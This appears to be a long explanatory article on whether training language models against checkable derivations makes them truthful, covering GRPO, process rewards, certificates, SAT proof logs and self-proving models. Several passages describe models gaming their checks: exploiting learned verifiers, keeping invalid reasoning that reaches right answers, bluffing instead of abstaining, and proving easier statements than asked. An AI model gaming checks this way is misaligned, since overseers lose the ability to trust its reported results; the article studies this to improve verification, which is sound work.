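# Training language models on checkable derivations: does it make them track the truth?

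## How a language model is trained on derivations that can be checked

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from probabilities learned in training. Part of that training now uses problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums, programming exercises and formal proofs. The model usually writes out its working before it answers, and researchers call this working a derivation, or trace. A derivation is checkable if a program or another judge can test it without trusting whoever wrote it. Developers adopted this training because it made models much better at mathematics and code. Whether it also makes what a model says more accurate, better argued and more honest is a separate question that is harder to test.

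*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A model might answer in any of the following ways.

- 77.
- The primes below 20 are 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19. They add up to 77.
- The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. They add up to 77.

Every answer gives the correct total, 77. When the answer is just a number, a reader can check only the total. The list with 9 is wrong, since 9 is 3 × 3 and the list omits 2 and 7, and it adds up to 77 only because 2 + 7 = 9. Only the derivation that lists the eight primes is correct at every step.

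### What the studies measure

Researchers on this subject measure four things that are easy to confuse. Answer accuracy is the share of final answers that are right. Trace validity is whether each step of a derivation follows, regardless of whether the final answer is right. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Abstention is declining to answer, for example with "I don't know".

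Suppose three models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A answers all 100 and claims to be certain of every answer. Model B also answers all 100 but states 70% confidence in each answer. Model C answers the 70 it can get right and declines the rest. An accuracy score gives each model 70, but a person who relied on the answers would form 30 false beliefs from Model A and none from Model C.

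From here on, truth-tracking means asserting a claim when it is true and not when it is false, with confidence that matches how often one is right. Accuracy, abstention and calibration together cover this definition for final answers. Trace validity also matters because a derivation is itself a series of assertions. A model that lists 9 among the primes has asserted something false, even if it then reports the right total.

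Validity is hard to measure in ordinary prose, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic school problems whose generator records every quantity and what it depends on. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut) and 21 salivary glands. The number of organs per manatee is the number of glands plus the number of ilea, which is 39. A derivation that adds the number of *manatees* to the number of ilea also gets 39, but it fails the check because it uses the wrong quantity. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of a small model's right answers came with invalid derivations. Models trained on deliberately scrambled derivations could answer well without producing a single valid one.

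### Verifiers, checkers and two tools

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an answer or a step. An exact program that does this is called a checker, and a trained model that does it, which can be wrong, is called a learned verifier. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if every right answer can be presented in a form it accepts.

For the prime problem, Lambert's checker uses a pattern match to extract the number from a box at the end of the response, then compares it with 77. This is sound for the total but doesn't check anything above it. It is also complete, because a model that finds the right total can always put it in the box, though a response that instead spells out "seventy-seven" outside the box fails. Tests for computer programs are weaker. Lambert's example asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers and tries it on only three inputs,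 expecting 0, 1 and 55, so a function that merely stored those three values would pass.

Some answers can come with a certificate (or witness), extra output that lets someone confirm the answer without redoing the work. Showing that 8,051 is not prime takes some effort, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, has long relied on certificates.

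Checking a whole derivation exactly requires steps that a program can read. The 2025 paper *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a small example, a proof that if A holds, then B implies A. The proof assumes A, then assumes B, restates A by referring to the first line, and concludes by a named rule that B implies A. Because every line includes its justification, a program can check it by its form alone.

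Two tools check derivations at scale. Lean is a language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas, including formulas about numbers, can all be true at once. To test a step, one gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If these cannot all be true at once, the conclusion follows from the premises.

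### Where checking enters training

Checking can filter the examples that a model imitates, label steps for the training of a learned verifier, or reward the model's own attempts.

Filtering is used in fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make a set of finished texts more probable. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with about ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every question in a large set. They kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle until the model stopped improving. For questions the model got wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint, collected reasoning that led to that answer, and trained on the reasoning with the hint removed.

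Zelikman and colleagues assumed that reasoning which ends in a right answer is better than reasoning which does not, and nobody checked the reasoning itself. The assumption is plausible on average, but one of their question sets offers five choices per question, so about a fifth of random guesses would pass the filter. Reasoning written backwards from a known answer is, if anything, more likely to justify the answer than to derive it.

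A learned verifier needs labelled examples too. Labels on whole solutions produce an outcome reward model, which estimates whether the final answer is right. Labels on steps produce a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people supply about 800,000 step labels. Math-Shepherd, a later method reviewed in *LeanPRM* (2026), avoids the expense of human labelling. It has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. This measures how promising a step is rather than whether it follows from the earlier ones, because a strong model can recover from a false step and a valid step may not lead to the answer. *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from Lean.

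As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses, a PRM trained on good labels still predicts whether a new step is correct rather than checking it, and optimisation can exploit errors in its predictions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, where they used a learned verifier to pick the best of many candidate solutions. Results improved up to about 400 candidates and then declined, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

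In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating finished text. A verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When a program does the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward can depend only on the final answer (an outcome reward) or on the individual steps (a process reward). Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks often have no deterministic check, so RLVR has developed mainly in mathematics and code.

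### One update of GRPO

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each attempt with a group of attempts at the same question. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory a second model would need.

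Say the model samples eight answers to the prime problem and the checker accepts three. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 3/8 = 0.375. In the simplest version of GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All eight primes, total 77 | 1 | +0.625 |
| List with 9 in place of 2 and 7, total 77 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Bare 77 | 1 | +0.625 |
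| Four answers with wrong totals | 0 | −0.375 each |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.375 |

Every token in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer. The update shifts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule removes the gain from moving any token's probability too far in one round, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

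The false list receives the same reward as the true one, so its tokens, including the 9, become more probable. An outcome reward corrects a false step only where that step changes an answer. Defenders of outcome rewards usually argue that a varied enough set of questions will weed out bad reasoning because it eventually produces wrong answers, and often this is true. But this mistake gives the right sum for every limit from 10 upwards, because 9 always replaces 2 + 7, so it goes unpenalised until a question asks, say, *how many* primes there are below 20. The table also shows that "I don't know" receives the same penalty as a wrong total, so the model loses nothing by guessing, which is the root cause of bluffing.

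A process reward can distinguish the two lists. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a process reward model (PRM) scores each step, the algorithm normalises the scores, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This method doesn't always penalise a false step. If a false opening step has a normalised score of −1 and the three sound steps after it have +0.5 each, the tokens in the false step get an advantage of +0.5.

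The original GRPO formula then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages become about +1.29 and −0.77. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed dropping the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. When only one attempt in eight succeeds, for example, the division raises that attempt's advantage from +0.875 to about +2.65. Lambert notes a drawback to dropping it, since a question that the model has solved just once may be the one most worth learning from. Practice varies, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that the version without division did better by 0.06 on average on the paper's measure of how faithfully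 a model expresses uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues also objected to dividing by answer length, because this penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one and so favours long wrong answers. They suggest that this may explain part of the growth in derivation length during training, which other researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning.

If the checker accepts all eight answers, or none, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question on that step. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, with groups of eight, an easy prompt contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run, compared with 2.14 for a prompt from the hardest set. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If the model always reaches the right answer through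 the same faulty derivation, the eight rewards are also identical, so an outcome reward will never correct the derivation.

### A short history

This line of work began in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI collected 8,500 school arithmetic word problems and trained verifiers on solutions labelled by their final answers. Using a verifier to pick the best of 100 candidate solutions helped about as much as using a model 30 times larger. They acknowledged that their labels counted right answers reached by flawed reasoning as correct. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on its own reasoning, and it scored 72.5% on a commonsense test, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times its size. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared supervision of steps with supervision of results and found similar rates of wrong final answers. Lightman and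 colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with harder problems and far more step labels, and their model trained with supervision of steps solved 78% of a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used outcome rewards on a large scale. The company sampled 16 attempts per question and rewarded the final answer and the format, without constraining the reasoning in between. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned verifiers for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long runs. It did use learned reward models for general requests, where no program could grade the response, but limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer exposure could lead to the same exploitation.

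## What certificates guarantee in formal methods

In 1991 the developers of LEDA, a library of programs for graphs and geometry, added a test for planarity. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. It is planar if someone can draw it without any edges crossing. The test used a well-known and provably correct algorithm, but in 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Mehlhorn and Näher, a graph that the test had labelled non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) reports that it took some days to find the programming mistake. The test had returned only "non-planar", with nothing to help users check the answer. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that the user can easily check.

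### Input, output and witness

An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, and a separate checker accepts or rejects x, y and w together. McConnell and colleagues require that checking be simple enough for people to trust the checker, and that a user be able to understand why an accepted witness proves that y is the right answer for x.

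The second demand rules out using a complete record of the program's computation as a certificate. A checker can easily confirm that the record shows the program running on x and ending in y. But this proves y right only if the program is correct, which is what the user doubted. Similarly, a faithful record of how a language model reached its answer is a certificate only if the steps are good reasons regardless of who wrote them.

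The two-colouring task is to colour every vertex of a graph red or green so that each edge joins a red vertex to a green one, or to report that this is impossible. A square with corners A, B, C and D can be two-coloured, and the witness is a colouring with A and C red and B and D green. The checker verifies that each of the four edges has one red end and one green end.

Adding the diagonal from A to C changes the answer to no, and the witness is the triangle A–B–C–A. If A is red, B must be green and C must be red, but then the edge from C back to A joins two red vertices. The same argument works for any closed loop with an odd number of edges, so the checker only has to confirm that the edges are in the graph, form a loop and are odd in number.

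Finding the loop is also easy. The algorithm colours one vertex red, colours its neighbours green, and continues outwards with alternating colours, recording where each vertex got its colour. Starting from A, it colours B, C and D green, so the edge between B and C has two green ends. Tracing both ends back to A produces the triangle. The programmer needs the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd loop to know that the search will succeed, but the user can check the loop without knowing the theorem.

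**Greatest common divisor.** For 30 and 21, the answer is g = 3 and the witness is the pair of numbers −2 and 3. The checker confirms that 3 divides both 30 and 21, and that

30 · (−2) + 21 · 3 = −60 + 63 = 3.

The first check shows that 3 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 30 and 21 also divides the left-hand side, and so divides 3.

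Neither check is enough alone. The answer 1 passes the division check, but no whole numbers s and t make 30s + 21t equal 1, since the sum is always a multiple of 3. The answer 6 has a valid equation, 30 · (−4) + 21 · 6 = 6, but 6 does not divide 21.

Euclid's algorithm produces the witness if we record each division and its remainder. For 30 and 21, the divisions are 30 = 21 + 9, 21 = 2 · 9 + 3 and 9 = 3 · 3. Working backwards, 3 = 21 − 2 · 9 = 21 − 2 · (30 − 21) = 3 · 21 − 2 · 30. Researchers have trained language models to produce this certificate.

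### Which programs can certify their answers

Many programs work only on suitable inputs. Binary search, for example, looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. If the number is missing, the witness is a pair of neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. This pair proves that the number is absent only if the list is sorted, and checking that would mean reading the whole list, which binary search is designed to avoid. Without that check, the witness proves only that the list is unsorted or the number is absent.

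McConnell and colleagues distinguish degrees of certification. A strongly certifying algorithm halts on every input, and its witness proves either that the input was unsuitable or that the output is correct, and shows which. A weakly certifying algorithm is only required to halt on suitable inputs, and its witness may not show which of the two is true.

McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness has a weakly certifying counterpart that is slower by at most a constant factor. If every input is suitable, the counterpart is strongly certifying. The witness consists of the program's text, the proof that it is correct, and the record of its run, so it includes the proof that the shortcut above lacked. They admit that this is impractical, since people mostly want certificates when they can't get a full correctness proof, but they take the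 result as encouragement to keep looking for natural witnesses.

Strong certification is sometimes impossible. One example is the task of finding what a given program returns on a given input, with a promise that the program will halt. Running the program solves this task, but a strongly certifying algorithm H would also have to halt when the promise is false. If H existed, one could build a program P that takes a program's text, applies H to that program with that same text as input, and returns something different from H's output. P would always halt because H does. When H is applied to P with P's own text as input, it would therefore have to return what P returns, but P is built to return something different, so H cannot exist.

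Monte Carlo algorithms are difficult to certify for a different reason. Such an algorithm makes random choices and returns the right answer with probability at least 3/4, for example, but doesn't indicate when it is wrong. If it could also produce a witness that a deterministic checker could test as quickly as the algorithm runs, a user could rerun it until a witness passed. This would take at most 4/3 runs on average and never give a wrong answer. Finding a way to produce such witnesses is therefore at least as hard as finding an equally fast algorithm that never errs.

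One solution is to let the checker make random choices. In 1977 Freivalds showed how to test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B without multiplying A by B. For matrices of 0s and 1s, with arithmetic modulo 2, the checker picks a random vector, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the vector. Each test detects a wrong C with probability at least one half, so the chance that twenty independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million. The guarantee is now probabilistic, but the user can make the probability as high as needed by running more tests.

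### Satisfiability: a short yes and a long no

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one of the alternatives in each clause must hold. To verify hardware and software, engineers typically write a formula that describes how a design could fail. An answer of "unsatisfiable" then means that the design cannot fail in that way, and if the answer is wrong, a fault goes undetected.

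The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* rules illustrate certificates with a formula of four variables, here named a to d:

1. a or b or not c
2. not a or not b or c
3. b or c or not d
4. not b or not c or d
5. a or c or d
6. not a or not c or not d
7. not a or b or d
8. a or not b or not d

Without clause 8, the formula is satisfiable. The witness sets a to false and b, c and d to true, and a checker can confirm it in one pass through the clauses.

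The formula with all eight clauses is unsatisfiable, and no single assignment can show this. Trying all 16 assignments would show it, but the number of assignments doubles with each extra variable. The certificate instead adds clauses one at a time until it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true. To check each new clause, a checker assumes the clause is false and follows the forced consequences until some clause has no alternative left.

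| Clause added | Supposition | Forced consequences | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a and b false | c false (1), d true (5) | 3 |
| a | a false | b true (first addition), d false (8), c true (5) | 4 |
| b | b false, with a already true | d true (7), c false (6) | 3 |
| empty clause | none; a and b already true | c true (2), d false (6) | 4 |

Real solvers write logs of this kind in the DRAT format. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) lists the format's design goals: proofs should be easy for solvers to write, compact, quick to check, and able to express every technique that the best solvers use. A DRAT log can also delete clauses, which makes later steps faster to check. The deletions themselves need no check, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

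To meet the last design goal, DRAT lets a solver add a clause that does not follow from the formula, as long as the addition preserves satisfiability. This means that if the formula had a solution before the addition, it still has one afterwards. The solver can then, for example, introduce a new variable as an abbreviation. If every step preserves satisfiability and the final formula has no solution, the original formula had none either. A DRAT log can therefore be a sound certificate that the original formula has no solution, even though some of its lines do not follow from that formula. A reader who took each line as a claim about the original formula would be misled.

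Competition organisers gradually began to require these logs. In 2011 the main track of the SAT Competition required an assignment for "satisfiable" but no proof for "unsatisfiable". Special tracks required proofs in 2013, and in 2014 the organisers made DRAT the only format. By 2026 the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* required every entrant in the main track to produce proofs of unsatisfiability. Solvers are highly optimised and change often, so checking each result is more practical than proving each new solver correct.

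Some runs in 2014 produced proof logs of over 100 gigabytes and hit the local storage limit. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest logs are now approaching a terabyte. A better format could shorten many of them, but no format can keep them all short unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal. They would be equal if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, but whether P equals NP is an open question.

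For some other problems too, one answer is easier to certify than the other. A graph is 3-connected if removing any two vertices leaves it connected. Two vertices whose removal disconnects the graph are a short witness that it is not 3-connected. For graphs that are 3-connected, the fastest certifying algorithm that McConnell and colleagues knew of in 2010 took time proportional to the square of the number of vertices, while algorithms that gave an answer without a certificate took linear time.

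If a model is rewarded only for certified answers, it can certify a correct "satisfiable" with one line of values, but a correct "unsatisfiable" might need a log far longer than the model can write, and would then go unrewarded. A verifier that requires these certificates is sound but in practice incomplete, and training against it could teach a model to look for solutions without teaching it to recognise when there are none.

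### Checking the checker

A certificate lets the user trust a simple checker instead of a more complicated program. LEDA's program for maximum matching looks for the largest set of edges in a graph such that no two share a vertex. The program has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. For years, when people asked about the checkers, Mehlhorn answered that they were simple enough to assume correct.

In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme, Mehlhorn et al. (2013) proved that checkers were correct instead of assuming it. They showed that each checker accepts exactly the witnesses that meet a stated condition, and that the condition implies a correct answer. They also discovered that LEDA's matching checker never confirmed that the edges in the matching belonged to the graph, so it could have accepted a faulty program's output containing edges that did not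 exist.

Checkers for DRAT logs are bigger and more heavily optimised, so they have more room for mistakes. DRAT-trim, the standard checker, once lacked a crucial check, so a specially constructed proof could make it accept a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. Its developers fixed the fault after another researcher found it while formalising the format.

A verified checker has to be fast enough to use. In *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and colleagues describe a proof log that took DRAT-trim about 1.5 seconds to check and their first verified checker about a week. The main fix was to move the search into an unverified tool, which works out which clauses force which consequences and writes this into the log as hints. The verified checker only has to confirm the hints, so a bad hint can make a check fail but cannot make the checker accept a false proof.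 Together with faster data structures, this cut the checking time from about a week to under 3 seconds.

### Proof-carrying code

A related idea deals with untrusted programs. The kernel of an operating system, its privileged core, can save time by running small pieces of code that applications supply, such as a packet filter that selects the network traffic an application needs. But a faulty or malicious filter inside the kernel could corrupt the whole machine.

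In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) have the consumer of the code, here the kernel, publish a safety policy. The producer, whoever supplies the code, attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each process, made up of a tag and a data word, each one word long. The policy allows the code to read its own entry and to write the data word there only if the tag is not zero. The code may not access any other entry.

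A fixed procedure turns the code and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is provable, every memory access is allowed. The producer must prove the formula, and the consumer recomputes it from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves that formula, not an easier one. For the packet filters, this check ran once and took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the code ran at full speed with no further safety checks. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the code still obeys the policy.

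Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* argues that the code's consumer has to trust only the program that validates proofs and the soundness of its own policy. The producer has to find the proof, which is usually much harder than checking it. The same division applies when language models are trained on formal proofs. If the trainer fixes the statement, the model can earn its reward only by proving it. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, it can also earn the reward by proving an easier statement than the question calls for.

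### What was proved and what was meant

The packet filters' policy covered memory safety, so a filter that discarded every packet would have satisfied it but been useless. No checker can detect this kind of failure, because the proof is valid and the fault is in what someone chose to prove.

McConnell and colleagues warn that checking whether a sorting program's output is in order is not enough, since the output must also contain the same elements as the input. A program that always returned an empty list would pass a check for order alone. The Fibonacci function that stores three values passes its tests because they, too, check only part of what the function should do.

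Translating between formats can create the same gap. An early soundness theorem for the verified SAT checkers stated that any formula with an accepted refutation is unsatisfiable. Heule and colleagues point out that this would hold even if the component that reads the input file were "evil" and always returned the empty clause. The checker would then correctly prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, but it might not be the formula in the file. Their final version returns the formula it proved unsatisfiable, so that a user can print it and compare it with the original file. Beyer (2025), in *Certifying Software Verification*, states the general rule that a certificate checker must check the original problem, whereas a proof checker checks only that the proof is consistent.

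Specialists make such slips too. In presenting the greatest common divisor, Alkassar and colleagues write at one point that the two numbers in the witness, s and t, are nonnegative. Taken literally, this means the theorem still holds, but 30 and 21 have no certificate, because 30s + 21t cannot equal their greatest common divisor, 3, unless s or t is negative. The error is harmless in an explanation, but a reward function that contained it would mark correct answers as wrong.

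Lean's kernel can check the steps of a proof, but people still have to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses what they meant. This takes a minute for a statement that a list is sorted, but it requires more expertise for a theorem in advanced mathematics.

### One output at a time

An accepted certificate shows that a program's output is correct for one input, which McConnell and colleagues call instance correctness, but not that the program will be right on its next run. They count it as an advantage that users need not care who wrote the program, how it works or whether someone has tampered with it, since an accepted answer is correct regardless.

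This makes certificates well suited to systems that nobody understands. Beyer gives the example of proving that a program that adds up at most 255 bytes, each at most 255, never produces a total above 65,025. A useful witness is the statement that after i rounds the total is at most 255 · i. It holds at the start, when i and the total are both zero, and each round adds at most 255, so after 255 rounds the total is at most 255 · 255 = 65,025. Beyer notes that untrusted methods such as AI can suggest such statements, because a validator will catch the wrong ones.

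Because the checker doesn't examine how an output was produced, a user who sees only the outputs that passed cannot tell a program that guesses wildly from one that reasons carefully. The share of outputs that pass is informative, but only about questions like those already asked, and only while the checker is running. A rejected output may still contain a right answer, because the fault may be only in the witness.

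An accepted certificate does not guarantee that the system that produced it will be accurate on unchecked questions. This hardly matters in formal methods, because the checker stays in place and the user discards whatever fails. But developers who train a language model against a checker usually want the model to remain accurate where no checker will be running.

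## Theory of models that prove their own answers

A certificate shows that one answer is right, but a developer also wants to know how often the model's answers will pass verification. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a Self-Proving model as one that answers a question and then proves to a fixed verifier that the answer is right. People write this verifier and prove that it is sound, rather than training it.

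### Proof by questioning

The model acts as the prover in an interactive proof, which extends the idea of a certificate by letting the verifier make random choices and ask questions. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, which may have unlimited computing power.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that two graphs are different, meaning that no renaming of the vertices turns one into the other. Nobody knows a short certificate that works for every such pair. In the interactive proof, the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its vertex names and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from the names, the shuffled graph contains no clue, so the prover is right only half the time. The chance that a false claim passes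 23 rounds is 1 in 2²³, or about one in eight million.

For a question x, let F(x) be the right answer and y the model's answer. Amit and colleagues require two things of the verifier:

- **Completeness.** Some honest prover always convinces the verifier when y = F(x).
- **Soundness.** For every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, the soundness error.

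The model's verifiability β is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn from a given distribution, after the model has responded to the verifier. Because β is an average over that distribution, it may drop to zero on harder questions. The soundness error s is a worst-case guarantee, so it stays the same.

A model with high verifiability must also be accurate, because the accepted answers are either right or wrong:

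β = Pr(accepted and right) + Pr(accepted and wrong) ≤ Pr(right) + s.

The model is therefore right with probability at least β − s. If the verifier accepts 96% of the time and s is 1%, at least 95% of the model's answers are right. The converse fails, because a model can be right every time and still be unable to prove any of its answers.

### Two ways to train a prover

Transcript Learning trains the model to reproduce, token by token, the prover's side of recorded exchanges that the verifier accepted. Amit and colleagues prove that each update, on average, follows the gradient of the *agreement*, the probability that the model's messages match the recorded ones exactly. Agreement can't exceed the verifiability β, because the verifier accepts any exact copy of an accepted exchange. Training therefore raises a lower bound on β.

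They also prove that training reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε after

N = 4C²B²L² / ε²

transcripts. C is the maximum number of tokens in a proof, B limits the size of the weights in a good solution, and L limits how fast the log-probabilities of tokens change with the weights. Doubling the length of the proofs quadruples the number of transcripts needed.

The theorem assumes that agreement is a concave function of the weights, so that training cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold for neural networks in general. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the weights achieves an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2, which restricts the transcripts. For 30 and 21, for example, the pairs (−2, 3) and (5, −7) are both valid certificates that the greatest common divisor is 3. If the transcripts used one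 or the other at random, no model could agree with them more than half the time, even if it proved every answer.

The transcripts can come from an honest prover that is fast enough to run many times. Otherwise, one can sometimes choose the proof first and build the question around it. Factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is generally hard, but it is easy to multiply some chosen primes, add one and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn patterns specific to the construction instead of a general method.

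Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) needs no records. The model answers a simulated verifier's questions, and its weights change only when the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues prove that the average update follows the gradient of β, but they leave open whether training converges. The starting model must already convince the verifier sometimes, so they suggest beginning with Transcript Learning.

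RLVF is very close to RLVR. Amit and colleagues describe RLVR as an implementation of their method with a penalty for drifting from the original model. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training against automatically checkable outcomes is now the dominant method for the later stages of training. But many RLVR checkers compare the model's answer with a stored one, such as 77 for the sum of the primes. A user with a new question has no stored answer, so they can't run this check. They can run a Self-Proving model's verifier, because it doesn't need a stored answer.

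### The test on greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. It had 6.3 million parameters and was trained only on this task. To prove an answer, it had to supply the two multipliers described earlier. The verifier that checks these multipliers never accepts a wrong answer, so s = 0. The researchers tested each model on 1,000 new pairs.

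| Training | Right answers | Right answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Amit and colleagues first reported 96.7% for training with intermediate steps, using a slightly larger model. The newest version of the paper reports 96.0% and adds the result for RLVF. The RLVF run took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, while a run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

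The intermediate steps are the divisions in Euclid's algorithm. The training text contains the first few divisions and then the multipliers, even when the algorithm needs more divisions to reach them. Models trained this way proved more answers than they could have by only carrying out the divisions shown, so they had learned something beyond copying the procedure.

The models that learned to write proofs gave about ten more wrong answers per thousand than the model that wrote only answers. Accuracy was already close to 100%, which left little room to improve, and the model wrote its answer before the steps and the proof, so neither could help it find the answer. But the proofs let a user filter out all of the last model's wrong answers by discarding the 4% of its output without accepted proofs. However, the verifier reads only the multipliers, so it can accept a proof even when the model's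 intermediate steps are invalid.

Much larger models also have more trouble with proving than with finding a method. Shu and colleagues gave models 100 tasks that required a certificate, an interactive proof, or a proof in an existing format such as Lean or DRAT. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 on average. A closer look at the 40 interactive tasks showed that it failed eight despite finding the right method. Causes of failure included mistakes in following the protocol and running out of time.

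### Learning a verifier for written reasoning

Reasoning in ordinary language usually has no exact checker, so developers train a verifier. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples this takes. Their verifier reads a problem and the steps so far, and accepts or rejects the latest step. The learner starts with a set of candidate verifiers, which they assume includes a perfect one.

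The weaker goal, *simple verification*, is to be right on most derivations drawn from the same source as the training examples. Each example comes with a label for its first faulty step, if it has one. The learner discards every candidate verifier that gets an example wrong. A candidate that errs on at least 5% of derivations survives m examples with probability at most 0.95^m. With a million candidates, 369 examples are enough to bring the chance that any such candidate survives below 1%. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates adds about 14 examples.

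This guarantee fails once a model uses the verifier's feedback to revise its derivations. If the verifier rejects step 4, the model can rewrite that step repeatedly until the derivation passes. Because of this feedback, the rewritten derivations no longer come from the source of the training examples, and the repeated attempts give the verifier many chances to make a mistake.

Balcan and colleagues define *trustable verification* as follows. On most problems, a trustable verifier must reject every faulty derivation, wherever it came from, while accepting correct ones. To learn such a verifier, they assume that a "gold standard" reasoner supplies correct derivations and that the set of possible steps is finite.

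The number of training problems needed depends on how many correct derivations each problem has. If there are only a few and the learner sees them all, it can treat any other derivation as faulty and generate its own negative examples. Then 369 problems are again enough to choose from a million candidate verifiers, with errors on at most 5% of problems. However, the chosen verifier will also reject valid derivations that the gold standard reasoner would not have written.

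If a problem has many correct derivations and the learner sees just one, chosen at random, it can no longer assume that the others are faulty. The safe rule is to accept a derivation only if every remaining candidate verifier accepts it. This rule never accepts a faulty derivation, but the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. To learn a verifier that accepts 90% of correct derivations on all but 5% of problems, the bound for a million candidates is about 139 million examples.

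Balcan and colleagues prove that some sets of candidate verifiers require this linear growth. Suppose each candidate rejects one block of derivations and accepts all the others, and only one block is faulty. A correct example shows that its own block is not the faulty one, but gives no other information about which block is. After 250,000 examples, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct derivations still has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty one.

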